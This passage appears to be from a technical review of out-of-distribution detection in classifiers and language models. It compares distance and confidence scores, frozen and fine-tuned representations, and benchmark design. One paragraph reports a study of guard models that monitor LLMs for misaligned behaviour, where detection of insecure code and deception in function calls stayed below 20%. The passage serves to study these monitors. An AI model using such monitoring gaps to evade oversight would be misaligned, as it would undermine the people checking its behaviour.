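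The method averages the token distances over the answer separately for each layer. A linear regression then predicts the answer's quality from a compressed version of these averages, with or without the sequence probability as an extra feature. Another version uses the 2023 hybrid score to combine the regression's output with the sequence probability. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested the approach on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using eleven summarisation and question-answering datasets, and report substantial improvements over existing methods.

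The measure behind that claim is the quality of the answers that remain as the system rejects the most uncertain ones, scaled between random and perfect rejection. The separate fact-checking test uses ROC and precision-recall curves. All of these measure ranking, not calibration error. The regression predicts a quality for each answer, so comparing those predictions with the graded quality, separately for familiar and unfamiliar prompts, would directly test whether confidence falls by the right amount.

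## The view that these detectors answer the wrong question

Confidence, distances between hidden states and combinations of the two all depend on what a network learned from its training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this is a basic flaw that no better formula can repair. Someone who runs a detector wants to know whether an input came from a different distribution than the reference set. A distance score measures how far the input's hidden state is from those of the training examples, and a confidence score measures how sure the network is about which label fits best. Both scores often correlate with whether the input came from a different distribution, so simple detectors do well on some benchmarks, but the correlation can fail. *Position* (2025), the peer-reviewed version of the argument, covers only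 classifiers trained with labels, and the longer version extends it to generative models.

The earlier film-review classifier could give a letter about a tax bill almost the same hidden state as a negative review. Li and colleagues make the same point with a classifier that tells cars from trucks. A dog may share some of the features the classifier uses to recognize trucks, so the classifier can label it a truck with high confidence. They stress that the dog is easy to tell from a truck, but training didn't require the network to represent the difference.

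### Hidden states that lack the difference or bury it

Li and colleagues built a small example of this by training a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. The network reached 95% accuracy. Its hidden states for images of dogs, which it had not been trained on, overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

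Li and colleagues tested how much the hidden states themselves limit detection. They trained an oracle, a linear classifier, on hidden states from both familiar and novel images, then tested it on held-out images of both kinds. Real detectors aren't trained on the novel images, so Li and colleagues treat the oracle's AUROC as the best that any score based on those hidden states could reach, and call the shortfall from 100% irreducible error. They used four networks trained on ImageNet, and on the harder novel sets even the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups.

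The oracle is a weaker bound than they suggest, because it is linear. In the earlier example of familiar inputs spread around a circle, no straight line separates them from novel inputs at the centre, but distance to the nearest familiar example separates them perfectly. The irreducible error may therefore be smaller than the oracle's error.

Detectors can also fail when the hidden states do contain the difference but it lies in only a few of hundreds of directions. Li and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on the familiar and novel hidden states together to find the directions along which they vary most. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the highest AUROC, and computed Mahalanobis distance using only those. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis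 distance and the oracle.

For one of the transformers, 32 directions chosen using ImageNet-OOD (images from outside ImageNet's thousand classes) improved detection of that set but significantly worsened detection of two other novel sets, Textures and iNaturalist.

For example, suppose the hidden states of booking requests vary equally along 100 independent directions. Jokes have the same spread, but their mean is three standard deviations away along the first direction. Tax questions also have the same spread, with a mean three standard deviations away along the second. Mahalanobis distance over all 100 directions has an AUROC of about 67% for either kind. Distance along the first direction alone has an AUROC of 97% for jokes and 50% for tax questions. A developer who has only booking requests can't know which direction to keep.

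The relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to cancel uninformative directions using only familiar data. In Li and colleagues' tests against ImageNet-OOD, it helped with the ResNets, but with the vision transformers it performed almost the same as the plain distance or worse.

### Outputs that mix two kinds of uncertainty

Another problem is that a classifier can be uncertain about the label of an image from a familiar source. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is right and a good classifier should be uncertain. Li and colleagues found that confidence-type scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. The networks were also as confident on striped textures, which belong to none of ImageNet's classes, as on familiar images, and detection was close to chance. Averaged across 14 networks and three novel sets, FPR95 was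 66.5% for the softmax baseline and above 60% for the maximum logit, entropy and energy.

Their evidence from language is one test of BART, a 2020 model, fine-tuned on Multi-NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs from many genres. The task is to say whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, and BART was 96.3% accurate. The novel inputs were from SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia. On SNLI, the four output scores had FPR95s between 95.0% and 95.7%. A score unrelated to the source would also accept 95% of the novel inputs, so the outputs carried no usable information about where a pair came from. For QNLI, the main text gives rates above 92%, although the appendix appears to list 83% to 88%.

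Whether the SNLI result counts as a failure depends on the definition of novelty. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, defines the task as detecting a shift in the labels and leaves what counts as a distribution to the application. SNLI and Multi-NLI have the same three labels, so by that definition the difference between them is mainly a background shift, which a classifier may not need to flag. Li and colleagues do not report BART's accuracy on SNLI. If BART classified SNLI's captions accurately, its confidence was warranted, as it was for the RTE classifier that Arora and colleagues tested on the same dataset. The experiment shows that BART's confidence cannot identify a sentence's source, but it doesn't show that BART was confident in wrong answers.

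### The remedies they reject

Hybrid scores combine distance and confidence on the assumption that the two fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis distance to a normalised softmax confidence, and also tested ViM, a published method that combines hidden states with logits. The sum improved detection for some networks on the Textures dataset, but neither method was consistently better than its components across the novel datasets. A classifier computes its logits from its last hidden state, so when a dog and a cat produce the same hidden state, they also get the same logits, and no combination of hidden state and logits can distinguish them.

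Outlier exposure shows the network novel examples during training and penalises confident answers on them. With $K$ labels, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[-\ln p(y \mid x)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln p(k \mid x')\Big].$$

With three labels, an outlier that gets probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4% adds 1.84 to the second average, while one that gets a third for each label adds the minimum, 1.10. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outliers from a set of small photographs. Detection of new classes improved on most test sets but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. However, accuracy fell by over 10% on images of familiar classes that had been altered or came from a different source. The training had lowered the network's confidence on a wide range of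 images, including some it could otherwise have classified.

A developer can instead add a label for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, because they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

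Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues object that this is uncertainty about the network's weights, which vanishes as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited pictures of airplanes, dogs and trucks, a Bayesian classifier would be certain of its weights, but it could still be shown pictures of other things. They trained a Bayesian output layer on these three classes and found that it got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the training set grew, until it performed about as well as an ordinary classifier.

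This objection is strongest for models with a fixed number of weights. In the earlier Gaussian-process example, adding a thousand copies of the single training example would leave the variance near 1 at a distance of 3. But SNGP only approximates a Gaussian process, using a fixed number of features, so enough varied data would shrink its variance too.

Larger networks and more pretraining data help, but slowly. The largest network Li and colleagues tested, a vision transformer pretrained on 142 million images, still had more than 5% irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD, and the best of six real detectors stayed well below the oracle. The exception was a group of networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-OOD comes from. Their AUROC jumped, although their accuracy on familiar images hardly changed. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on data like the novel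 inputs "softens the misspecification".

### The best-fitting density is not the best detector

They argue that generative models estimate the wrong quantity, $p(x)$, because the density of familiar inputs alone does not determine the likelihood ratio. In their one-dimensional example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, $N(0,1)$, and novel inputs follow $N(2,1)$. The developer models the familiar data as $N(\mu,1)$ and flags inputs far from $\mu$, where the density is low. The best fit is $\mu = 0$.

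The AUROC has a closed form. A novel draw $x'$ scores as less familiar than a familiar draw $x$ when $(x'-\mu)^2 > (x-\mu)^2$, which is the same as

$$(x' - x)(x' + x - 2\mu) > 0.$$

The two factors are independent, with means of 2 and $2 - 2\mu$ and a variance of 2 each. The AUROC is $AB + (1-A)(1-B)$, where $A = \Phi(\sqrt{2}) = 0.921$, $B = \Phi(\sqrt{2}\,(1-\mu))$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The table gives the AUROC for three models and their divergence from the familiar distribution, $\mu^2/2$. The last column repeats the calculation for novel inputs on the other side, from $N(-2,1)$.

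| Model mean $\mu$ | Divergence from familiar data | AUROC, novel inputs around 2 | AUROC, novel inputs around −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 91.9% | 50.0% |
| −2 | 2 | 92.1% | 14.5% |

Moving the model away from the familiar data improves detection of the inputs around 2. Li and colleagues note that the optimum is $\mu = -\infty$, where the fit is infinitely bad. There the detector ranks inputs by $x$, as the true likelihood ratio $e^{2x-2}$ does.

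The last column weakens the lesson, though. The shifted models do better only because whoever chose them knew which side the novel inputs would come from. If novel inputs are equally likely to come from either side, the ratio is proportional to $e^{2x} + e^{-2x}$, which rises with the distance from 0. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible test is then to flag inputs with low density under the best-fitting model. In this example, a developer loses about 6.6 points by not knowing the novel distribution, but that is no reason to prefer a badly fitting model when the distribution is unknown.

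Experiments on real images show the same conflict between fit and detection. Li and colleagues took the Gaussians that Mahalanobis distance fits to a ResNet-50's hidden states and gradually replaced their covariance with the identity matrix. The fit to the familiar data got worse at each step, and detection of ImageNet-OOD got better. With normalizing flows trained on celebrity faces, a higher likelihood for faces did not consistently improve detection of CIFAR-10. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet was very poor at detecting Textures but reasonably good at detecting iNaturalist.

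Li and colleagues also question how much detail a density should capture. If half of the familiar animals are dogs of 1,000 breeds and half are cats of 10 breeds, an exact model gives a typical dog breed a hundredth of the probability of a typical cat breed. The dogs would then look far more novel than the cats, but a user looking for other species wants both treated alike. Typicality tests involve a similar choice, because the result depends on which statistic is tested. For a standard Gaussian in many dimensions, the origin is highly atypical by its length but perfectly typical by the average of its coordinates. Li and colleagues conclude that what counts as novel is up to the user.

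### Their recommendations and a reply

Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether the aim is to detect a shift or to cope with it. For noisy images, or scans from a different hospital, they would rather have a model that still answers correctly than one that flags the input. Network designers deliberately make predictions insensitive to such changes, so using those predictions to detect the changes works against the design. By this standard, a BART model that handled captions as well as other sentences would be working as it should. For new classes, they consider an "anything else" label the most natural fix, but only if its examples represent the inputs that will arrive, which is often unrealistic. They recommend extensive pretraining as a partial help and call for methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input came from elsewhere. Likelihood ratios have this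 form, and Zhang and Wischik defend them for that reason, but computing the ratios still requires a guess about the novel source.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, is one direct reply. It accepts the gap between oracles and real detectors but shows that some apparent failures have a simpler cause. On a benchmark of scanned documents, a detector scored an AUROC of 32.6% because the "novel" class, memos, was among the classes used to train the network and fit the detector. After Balachandran removed memos from both and retrained, the AUROC rose to 91.1%. The same mistake probably does not explain Li and colleagues' results. Balachandran looked for signs of it in 24 standard pairs of image datasets and found them in only one, where he attributes them to the similarity of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, though his search did not include ImageNet.

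### Whether the argument carries over to language models

Almost all of Li and colleagues' evidence comes from image classifiers, and they tested no distance score on text. The missing-features problem should be milder in language models. A network trained from scratch to classify airplanes, cats and trucks can do so without representing dogs, but a model pretrained on varied text has to represent topic, style and genre to predict it well. The pretraining corpus also probably contains most of the kinds of text that would be novel in a downstream task, much as ImageNet-21K contains the images in ImageNet-OOD. Consistent with this, Uppaal and colleagues separated newsgroup posts from other kinds of text almost perfectly using the hidden states of a small pretrained model.

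The problem of buried features seems to persist. Balachandran fine-tuned RoBERTa on 20 Newsgroups without the group on Mac hardware, which then served as the novel text. An oracle trained on the hidden states separated this group from the familiar topics with an AUROC of 91%, so the hidden states contained the distinguishing information, but the better of two detectors fitted to the familiar topics, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, reached only 57%.

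He explains the gap with a short result. If familiar and novel hidden states are Gaussian with the same covariance $\Sigma$, and their means differ by $\Delta$, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance depends on $\Delta$ only through the length

$$\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta \rVert,$$

which is the size of the shift in standard deviations. The direction of the shift has no effect on the score, whereas an oracle can use it. In the example with 100 directions, jokes and tax questions get the same AUROC for this reason. This gap is small when the shift is large, so it matters most for novelty close to the reference set.

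His other comparisons are harder to interpret. When RoBERTa was fine-tuned on film-review sentences and tested with newsgroup posts as the novel text, the oracle reached 99.4% and Mahalanobis distance 92.7%. But this oracle used a 77-number summary of how the hidden state changes when some attention heads are switched off, while the distance used the hidden state itself. In a variant of this test with news articles, Mahalanobis distance scored higher than the oracle, 94.0% to 91.8%, so the oracle in these comparisons is not an upper limit on what a detector can do.

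### Whether a detector has to be right about the source

Li and colleagues judge detectors by whether they identify an input's source, but most users want to avoid wrong answers. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a detector that never gets the source wrong and counted how many of an image classifier's errors it caught. Across 18 tests with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93%, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. The detector caught an even smaller share when the novel images were altered versions of familiar ones. They argue for judging detectors by the errors they catch.

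Conversely, a score can be useful even when it misidentifies a familiar input as novel. *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024) reports that most existing detectors confuse a classifier's mistakes on familiar images with novel images. This is a fault if the goal is to detect novelty, but a system meant to withhold doubtful answers should withhold them in both cases.

Such scores have also helped in a recent test on language models. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) added Mahalanobis distance and perplexity to a guard model, which looks for misaligned behaviour. With Gemma 2 9B, the combination caught 7 percentage points more of the misaligned cases on average than the guard alone, and did better on all but one test set. These gains were more consistent than those Li and colleagues found from hybrid scores on images. But on some test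 sets, including insecure code and deception in function calls, every method caught less than 20% of the cases.

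## Whether pretrained or fine-tuned representations detect novelty better

Li and colleagues' objection, that a network may not represent what makes an input novel, may apply differently to pretrained and fine-tuned networks. A developer who wants a distance score therefore has to choose between the hidden states of the frozen (unchanged) pretrained network and those of a copy fine-tuned on the reference set. Two studies appear to reach opposite conclusions about which detects novelty better.

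### Intent requests and newsgroup posts

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, fine-tuned several networks to classify requests to dialogue systems by intent, then tested how well each detected requests that matched none of the intents. The table gives the AUROC.

| Network and score | CLINC | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
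| Likelihood ratio from two small LSTMs | 91.4% | 97.7% | 83.5% |
| Convolutional network, Mahalanobis distance | 95.2% | 98.1% | 87.1% |
| RoBERTa, softmax confidence | 97.1% | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% | 99.8% | 97.6% |

They concluded that fine-tuning with intent labels is crucial for detecting novelty. Their evidence on frozen RoBERTa is a heat map in which supported and unsupported CLINC requests look almost the same. In the work on relative Mahalanobis distance, plain Mahalanobis distance with BERT had an AUROC of 75.5% on CLINC before fine-tuning and 97.9% after.

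Uppaal and colleagues compared frozen RoBERTa with copies fine-tuned in three ways for ten epochs, or passes through the training data. One method used the ordinary classification loss (cross-entropy), another first trained the model to fill in hidden words in the reference set, and the third added a contrastive loss based on the class labels. With 20 Newsgroups as the reference set and RTE's sentence pairs as the novel text, the best fine-tuned copy had an FPR95 of 24.8% and the frozen model 0%. For each of seven kinds of far novelty, Mahalanobis distance in the frozen model accepted at most 1.2% of the novel texts, compared with 8.7% to 28.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

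Both studies used CLINC requests. Podolskiy and colleagues' detector had to distinguish unsupported requests from supported ones, whereas Uppaal and colleagues' detector had to distinguish CLINC requests from newsgroup posts. So the studies disagree mostly because one tested near novelty and the other far novelty.

Uppaal and colleagues also tested near novelty by splitting the topics of NewsCategory, a collection of HuffPost news items, into familiar and novel ones. The frozen model did worst on this test.

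| Score | Frozen | Fine-tuned with contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, AUROC | 55.0% | 87.7% |
| Nearest neighbour, AUROC | 81.6% | 92.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, FPR95 | 93.9% | 46.7% |
| Nearest neighbour, FPR95 | 84.5% | 46.5% |

The frozen model's result depends heavily on the choice of score. Nearest neighbours found a good deal of information that Mahalanobis distance missed, so the 55.0% reflects the detector as much as the hidden states. But even nearest neighbours accepted most novel items as familiar.

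### Domain clusters and class clusters

Uppaal and colleagues attribute their results to how pretraining and fine-tuning arrange texts. Pretraining puts each domain, such as newsgroup posts or film reviews, in its own cluster, so text from another domain is far from all the familiar text. Fine-tuning splits the familiar cluster into one cluster per class. The network still classifies text from another domain as one of those classes, but the text fits none of them well and ends up between their clusters.

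The angles between hidden states show how fine-tuning can make foreign text harder to detect. In frozen RoBERTa, the centres of the 20 newsgroup topics are on average 1.5 degrees apart, and posts are 4.3 degrees from their own topic's centre, so the topics form a single cluster. After one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning, the centres are 91 degrees apart and posts are 19.6 degrees from their own topic's centre. Suppose a foreign text is 15 degrees from the centre of the frozen model's cluster, which is 3.5 times the typical distance of a familiar post. If fine-tuning moves the text halfway between two perpendicular topic centres, it is 45 degrees from each. This is further in absolute terms but only 2.3 times the new typical distance, so the text is harder to detect.

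Fine-tuning has the opposite effect on near novelty. In the frozen model, novel news topics fell in the same domain cluster as the familiar ones and were, on average, only 0.14 degrees further from the nearest class centre than familiar items were. One epoch of ordinary fine-tuning raised the difference to 12.2 degrees.

In the fine-tuned models, detection with the $k$-th nearest neighbour stayed strong until $k$ reached about 400 to 600, the size of a newsgroup class. Beyond that, even a familiar post's $k$-th neighbour lies outside its own class. The frozen model showed no such limit, as one would expect if its representations form a single cluster.

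Podolskiy and colleagues found similar class clusters in fine-tuned RoBERTa but considered them an advantage. The centre vectors of CLINC's 150 intents were nearly perpendicular and about equally long, and requests were close to their own centres. Familiar requests therefore vary mainly within the 150 or so directions that the centres define, and vary little in the hidden state's many other directions. Mahalanobis distance is very sensitive to those other directions because it measures deviations relative to the familiar spread. If the familiar variance in one of them is 0.01, a familiar request adds about 1 to the squared distance, while an unfamiliar request that deviates by 0.5 adds 25.

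The two accounts are compatible. With this distance, a novel text that lies outside the class directions is easy to detect, while one that falls between centres along those directions is harder. Some novel requests fall on a familiar centre. For example, CLINC has an intent for sending text messages, and the fine-tuned model accepted "read my friend's text message" as familiar. Podolskiy and colleagues call such pairs, where a system supports only one of two related actions, the greatest remaining challenge.

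*Trust The Typical* (2026), one of the later works to repeat the clustering explanation, describes a paradox in which the fine-tuning needed for a task degrades the geometry needed for detection. This is a fair description for far novelty, but for near novelty the same fine-tuning creates much of the geometry that detection uses.

### The effect of longer fine-tuning

Uppaal and colleagues also measured accuracy and detection after every epoch. The table gives the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance under ordinary fine-tuning. The last two columns give the classifier's accuracy on familiar text.

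| Familiar and novel text | Frozen | 1 epoch | 10 epochs | Accuracy, 1 epoch | Accuracy, 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups and RTE | 100.0% | 96.1% | 94.5% | 79.1% | 85.8% |
| IMDB and SST-2 film reviews | 99.6% | 95.1% | 89.3% | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| NewsCategory, familiar and novel topics | 55.0% | 82.9% | 88.7% | 74.5% | 89.0% |

They recommend early stopping, which means ending fine-tuning before detection declines much. On film reviews, this sacrifices almost no accuracy, since nine further epochs raised accuracy by only 0.1 points while raising FPR95 from 25.4% to 61.8%. On newsgroup posts, it means giving up almost 7 points of accuracy to keep 1.6 points of AUROC, which few developers would accept. On the news topics, stopping after one epoch gives worse accuracy and worse detection than training longer.

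The choice of score changes this last result. Nearest neighbours detected the novel news topics with an AUROC of 92.7% after one epoch, 93.4% after three and 92.4% after ten, so almost all the benefit of fine-tuning came in the first epoch. A developer who used nearest neighbours and stopped after about three epochs would have had the best detection, but an accuracy of 84.2% instead of 89.0%. However, a developer without novel text can measure only accuracy and has to guess when detection starts to fall.

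Another way to preserve the frozen hidden states is to train only a classification layer on top of them. For 20 Newsgroups, Uppaal and colleagues reached only 61% accuracy this way after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of training the whole network. *ReMaD* (2026) proposes collecting statistics from a frozen embedding model and using them for both classification and detection, with no training. If its accuracy matches that of fine-tuned classifiers, there would be no trade-off between accuracy and detection. Until then, the simplest solution is to keep both networks and use the fine-tuned one to answer and the frozen one to detect unfamiliar text, which requires a second pass.

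### What pretraining and unlabelled text contribute

Fine-tuned models owe much of their detection ability to pretraining. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained classifiers on SST-2's film-review sentences and used softmax confidence to detect five other kinds of text. The average AUROC was 54.2% for a model that only counts words, 49.3% for an LSTM with pretrained word vectors, 88.1% for BERT and 88.7% for RoBERTa. On newsgroup posts, the word-counting model's AUROC was 17%, meaning it was usually more confident on those posts than on film reviews.

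The amount of pretraining data does not explain this gap, since GloVe word vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that diverse data and self-supervised training both help, without settling on either as the explanation. They fine-tuned all their classifiers and used confidence as the score, so the study shows that pretraining helps but does not compare frozen hidden states with fine-tuned ones.

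Developers can also fine-tune without labels, which adapts the network to the reference set without training it to separate classes. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021) tried two ways of doing this in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*. One trains the model to fill in hidden words in the familiar text, and the other trains it to tell familiar text from sentences in Wikipedia and books. For detection, they computed a Mahalanobis distance at each of twelve layers and used a one-class support vector machine, a standard anomaly detector, to learn how to weight the distances.

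With SST as the reference set, frozen RoBERTa detected text from four other sources with an AUROC of 99.8%, and adaptation raised this only to 99.9%. For BERT, adaptation raised the AUROC from 93.3% to 98.1%. On CLINC with the intent labels removed, adaptation helped but fell well short of what Podolskiy and colleagues achieved with labels.

| RoBERTa on CLINC | Intent labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
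| Frozen, best single layer | No | 59.9% |
| Frozen, distances from twelve layers | No | 78.6% |
| Adapted in both ways, distances from twelve layers | No | 84.4% |
| Fine-tuned on the intents, distance to class centres | Yes | 98.4% |

The rows differ in both detector and training, and the two studies may have used different sizes of RoBERTa. Still, combining layers raised the AUROC by almost 19 points without changing the network, which again suggests that frozen hidden states contain more information about near novelty than a simple score can capture. Adaptation without labels added only 6 points.

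The results also help show which stage of training weakens the detection of far novelty. Xu and colleagues' adapted models kept their ability to detect foreign text. Uppaal and colleagues adapted a model by filling in hidden words and then trained it on labels, and it lost some of this ability. Its AUROC against RTE fell from 95.5% after one epoch of training on labels to 91.9% after ten. Learning to separate classes therefore seems to cause the loss, as the clustering explanation predicts, although nobody compared the two stages in one experiment.

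### LLaMA models and generative fine-tuning

BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which read a whole text at once, while chatbots use decoders, which predict each token from those before it. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested decoders from the LLaMA family with 7 to 65 billion parameters, representing each text by the hidden state of its last token. In frozen models of every size, Mahalanobis and cosine distance both detected far novelty with AUROCs of at least 99%. Softmax confidence and energy were unreliable (energy's AUROC was 36.8% in one test), probably because a frozen model often doesn't produce the label names these scores rely on.

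The near-novelty test used banking and travel requests from CLINC, with half the intents in each domain treated as familiar and the other half as novel.

| Model | Banking, Mahalanobis | Banking, cosine | Travel, Mahalanobis | Travel, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, frozen | 89.6% | 89.1% | 89.5% | 88.7% |
| LLaMA 65B, frozen | 95.1% | 95.6% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
| LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned | 95.8% | 96.4% | 98.0% | 97.8% |

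Fine-tuning the 7B model worked about as well as using the frozen 65B model. Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at detecting unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones, but the improvement was uneven. On banking requests, the frozen 30B model was no better than the frozen 7B model with Mahalanobis distance, and most of the gain came at 65B.

Liu and colleagues used generative fine-tuning, which trained the model to write the label's name as a continuation of the text. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to each layer. On far novelty, this avoided the decline that Uppaal and colleagues reported. After fine-tuning on newsgroup posts, the 7B model classified 94.4% of them correctly, and Mahalanobis distance still had an AUROC of 99.5%, compared with 99.7% for the frozen model. When Liu and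 colleagues replaced the layer that predicts tokens with a classification layer, every detector did worse. Generative fine-tuning also created class clusters, but unfamiliar texts stayed clearly apart from them.

This comparison uses only one dataset, SST-2. Model size, training objective and number of trainable weights all differed from those in the RoBERTa experiments, so part of the advantage of generative fine-tuning may come from LoRA. Yang and colleagues' survey nonetheless presents that advantage as a general finding about language models.

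### One example per class and the isotropy explanation

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on one example per class and used one per class as the reference for detection. Cosine distance still had an AUROC of 99.1% when the familiar text was newsgroup posts, 95.4% for film-review sentences, 90.5% for banking requests and 91.0% for travel requests. The model classified only 46% to 59% of familiar texts correctly, so detection worked well with less training data than classification needed.

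With one example per class, Mahalanobis distance scored exactly 50% in all four cases. Each example is its own class mean, so every deviation is zero and the covariance matrix is too. A pseudo-inverse of that matrix gives every input a distance of zero. With five examples per class, Mahalanobis distance rose to 86% or more, but cosine distance still scored higher in all four tests.

Liu and colleagues attribute the success of cosine distance to isotropy, which means that hidden states point in many directions instead of crowding into a narrow cone. For $n$ sentences they measure the opposite, anisotropy, as the average cosine similarity between pairs:

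$$A = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\left|\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(z_i, z_j)\right|.$$

On CLINC the value was 0.9991 for RoBERTa and 0.4731 for LLaMA 7B, which correspond to angles of about 2 and 62 degrees between typical sentences. LLaMA's hidden states are much more spread out than RoBERTa's, though still far from perfectly isotropic, which would give a value near 0.

A narrow cone does not by itself prevent detection, because AUROC depends only on how inputs rank. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, cosine distance in frozen RoBERTa reached an AUROC of 99.8% with newsgroup posts as the reference set, the same as LLaMA. With film-review sentences it reached 91.9%, compared with LLaMA's 99.0%, so crowding may hurt in some cases.

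The cone explanation fits fine-tuned models less well. On banking requests, fine-tuned RoBERTa had an AUROC of only 82.1% with Mahalanobis distance and often mistook questions about bills for questions about bank balances. Liu and colleagues blame the cone, but Podolskiy and colleagues found that fine-tuning had already spread RoBERTa's class centres until they were almost perpendicular. A simple test would be to subtract the average hidden state from every frozen RoBERTa vector, which removes much of the shared direction, and see whether cosine distance then works as well as it does with LLaMA.

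### Tests on newer models

The LLaMA models date from 2023, and later work on frozen models points the same way. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on CLINC and SST, without labels or fine-tuning. One detector was Mahalanobis distance to a single mean. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the familiar hidden states and uses it to estimate the slope $s(z)$ of their log-density and its curvature $\kappa(z)$. It then computes

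$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{\kappa(z)}$$

and flags inputs whose $T$ is unusual among familiar ones. For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, $s(z) = -z$ and $\kappa(z) = d$, so $T$ is $\lVert z\rVert^2/d$. That is close to 1 for typical inputs and 0 at the exact centre. ReSCOPED would therefore flag an input at the centre, which Mahalanobis distance treats as the most familiar of all.

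With frozen BERT, ReSCOPED beat Mahalanobis distance on CLINC but did worse on SST. As Qwen3 grew, both detectors improved and the gap between them became negligible. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less when the hidden states are good. The result was similar for near novelty in images, where ReSCOPED on a large frozen network distinguished CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 94.3%, close to the scores of fine-tuned networks. On Qwen3-4B, ReSCOPED adds about 5.4 milliseconds per input and can run before the model starts its answer.

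*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) also works with decoders and needs no labels or novel examples. It fits a small auxiliary model to how the language model's activations for a text change from layer to layer, whereas Zhang and colleagues' likelihood ratio needs a fine-tuned copy of the whole model.

Barkley and colleagues varied the size and family of the network, and Liu and colleagues varied the size and the fine-tuning on the reference set, but neither study isolated the effect of training a model to follow instructions and converse. This instruction tuning is generative, and generative fine-tuning did little harm in Liu and colleagues' experiments. However, it also teaches the model to respond in a uniform style to very different requests, which could make its representations of different domains more similar. Scoring the same inputs with a base model and its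 instruction-tuned version would isolate the effect, and open-weight families such as Qwen3 make this experiment easy to run.

### Matching the representation to the novelty

A frozen network with a distance score is the better choice when the unfamiliar text is likely to be of a different kind, such as a tax form pasted into a film-review system, and it needs no labels. Fine-tuning on labelled examples helps most when the text has a new intent or topic but familiar language. If examples are scarce, nearest neighbours or cosine distance are safer than Mahalanobis distance. A large frozen decoder narrows the gap with fine-tuning on near novelty, but it takes more resources to run. Storing its weights in 8 bits saves memory but can reduce accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' test on far novelty, it cut the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 99.1% to 95.5%.

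A developer who expects both kinds of unfamiliar input could run one detector on the frozen network and another on the fine-tuned network, and flag an input if either detector does. Each detector would need a stricter threshold to keep the total number of false alarms the same, since two detectors that each reject 5% of familiar inputs could together reject almost 10%. None of these studies measured how many unfamiliar inputs the pair would still detect at those thresholds.

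## What near and far novelty benchmarks measure

The advice to use frozen networks for far novelty and fine-tuned ones for near novelty is based on benchmark scores, which depend on where the novel texts come from. Nobody can sample from everything unfamiliar, so researchers approximate it by pairing two existing datasets, holding out some classes of one dataset, or asking people to write requests that a system does not support.

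### Building a test set

Zhang and colleagues test far novelty with pairs of datasets and near novelty by splitting the classes of one dataset. Pairing takes little work because the datasets already exist. Colombo and colleagues found no consensus on a benchmark for text and adopted a suite in which four classification datasets take turns as the reference set. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, 20 Newsgroups contains newsgroup posts, and TREC-10 contains questions sorted by the type of answer they need. For each reference set, the other three serve as novel text, along with sentence pairs from RTE and Multi-NLI, image captions from Multi30K and English sentences from the translation dataset WMT16.

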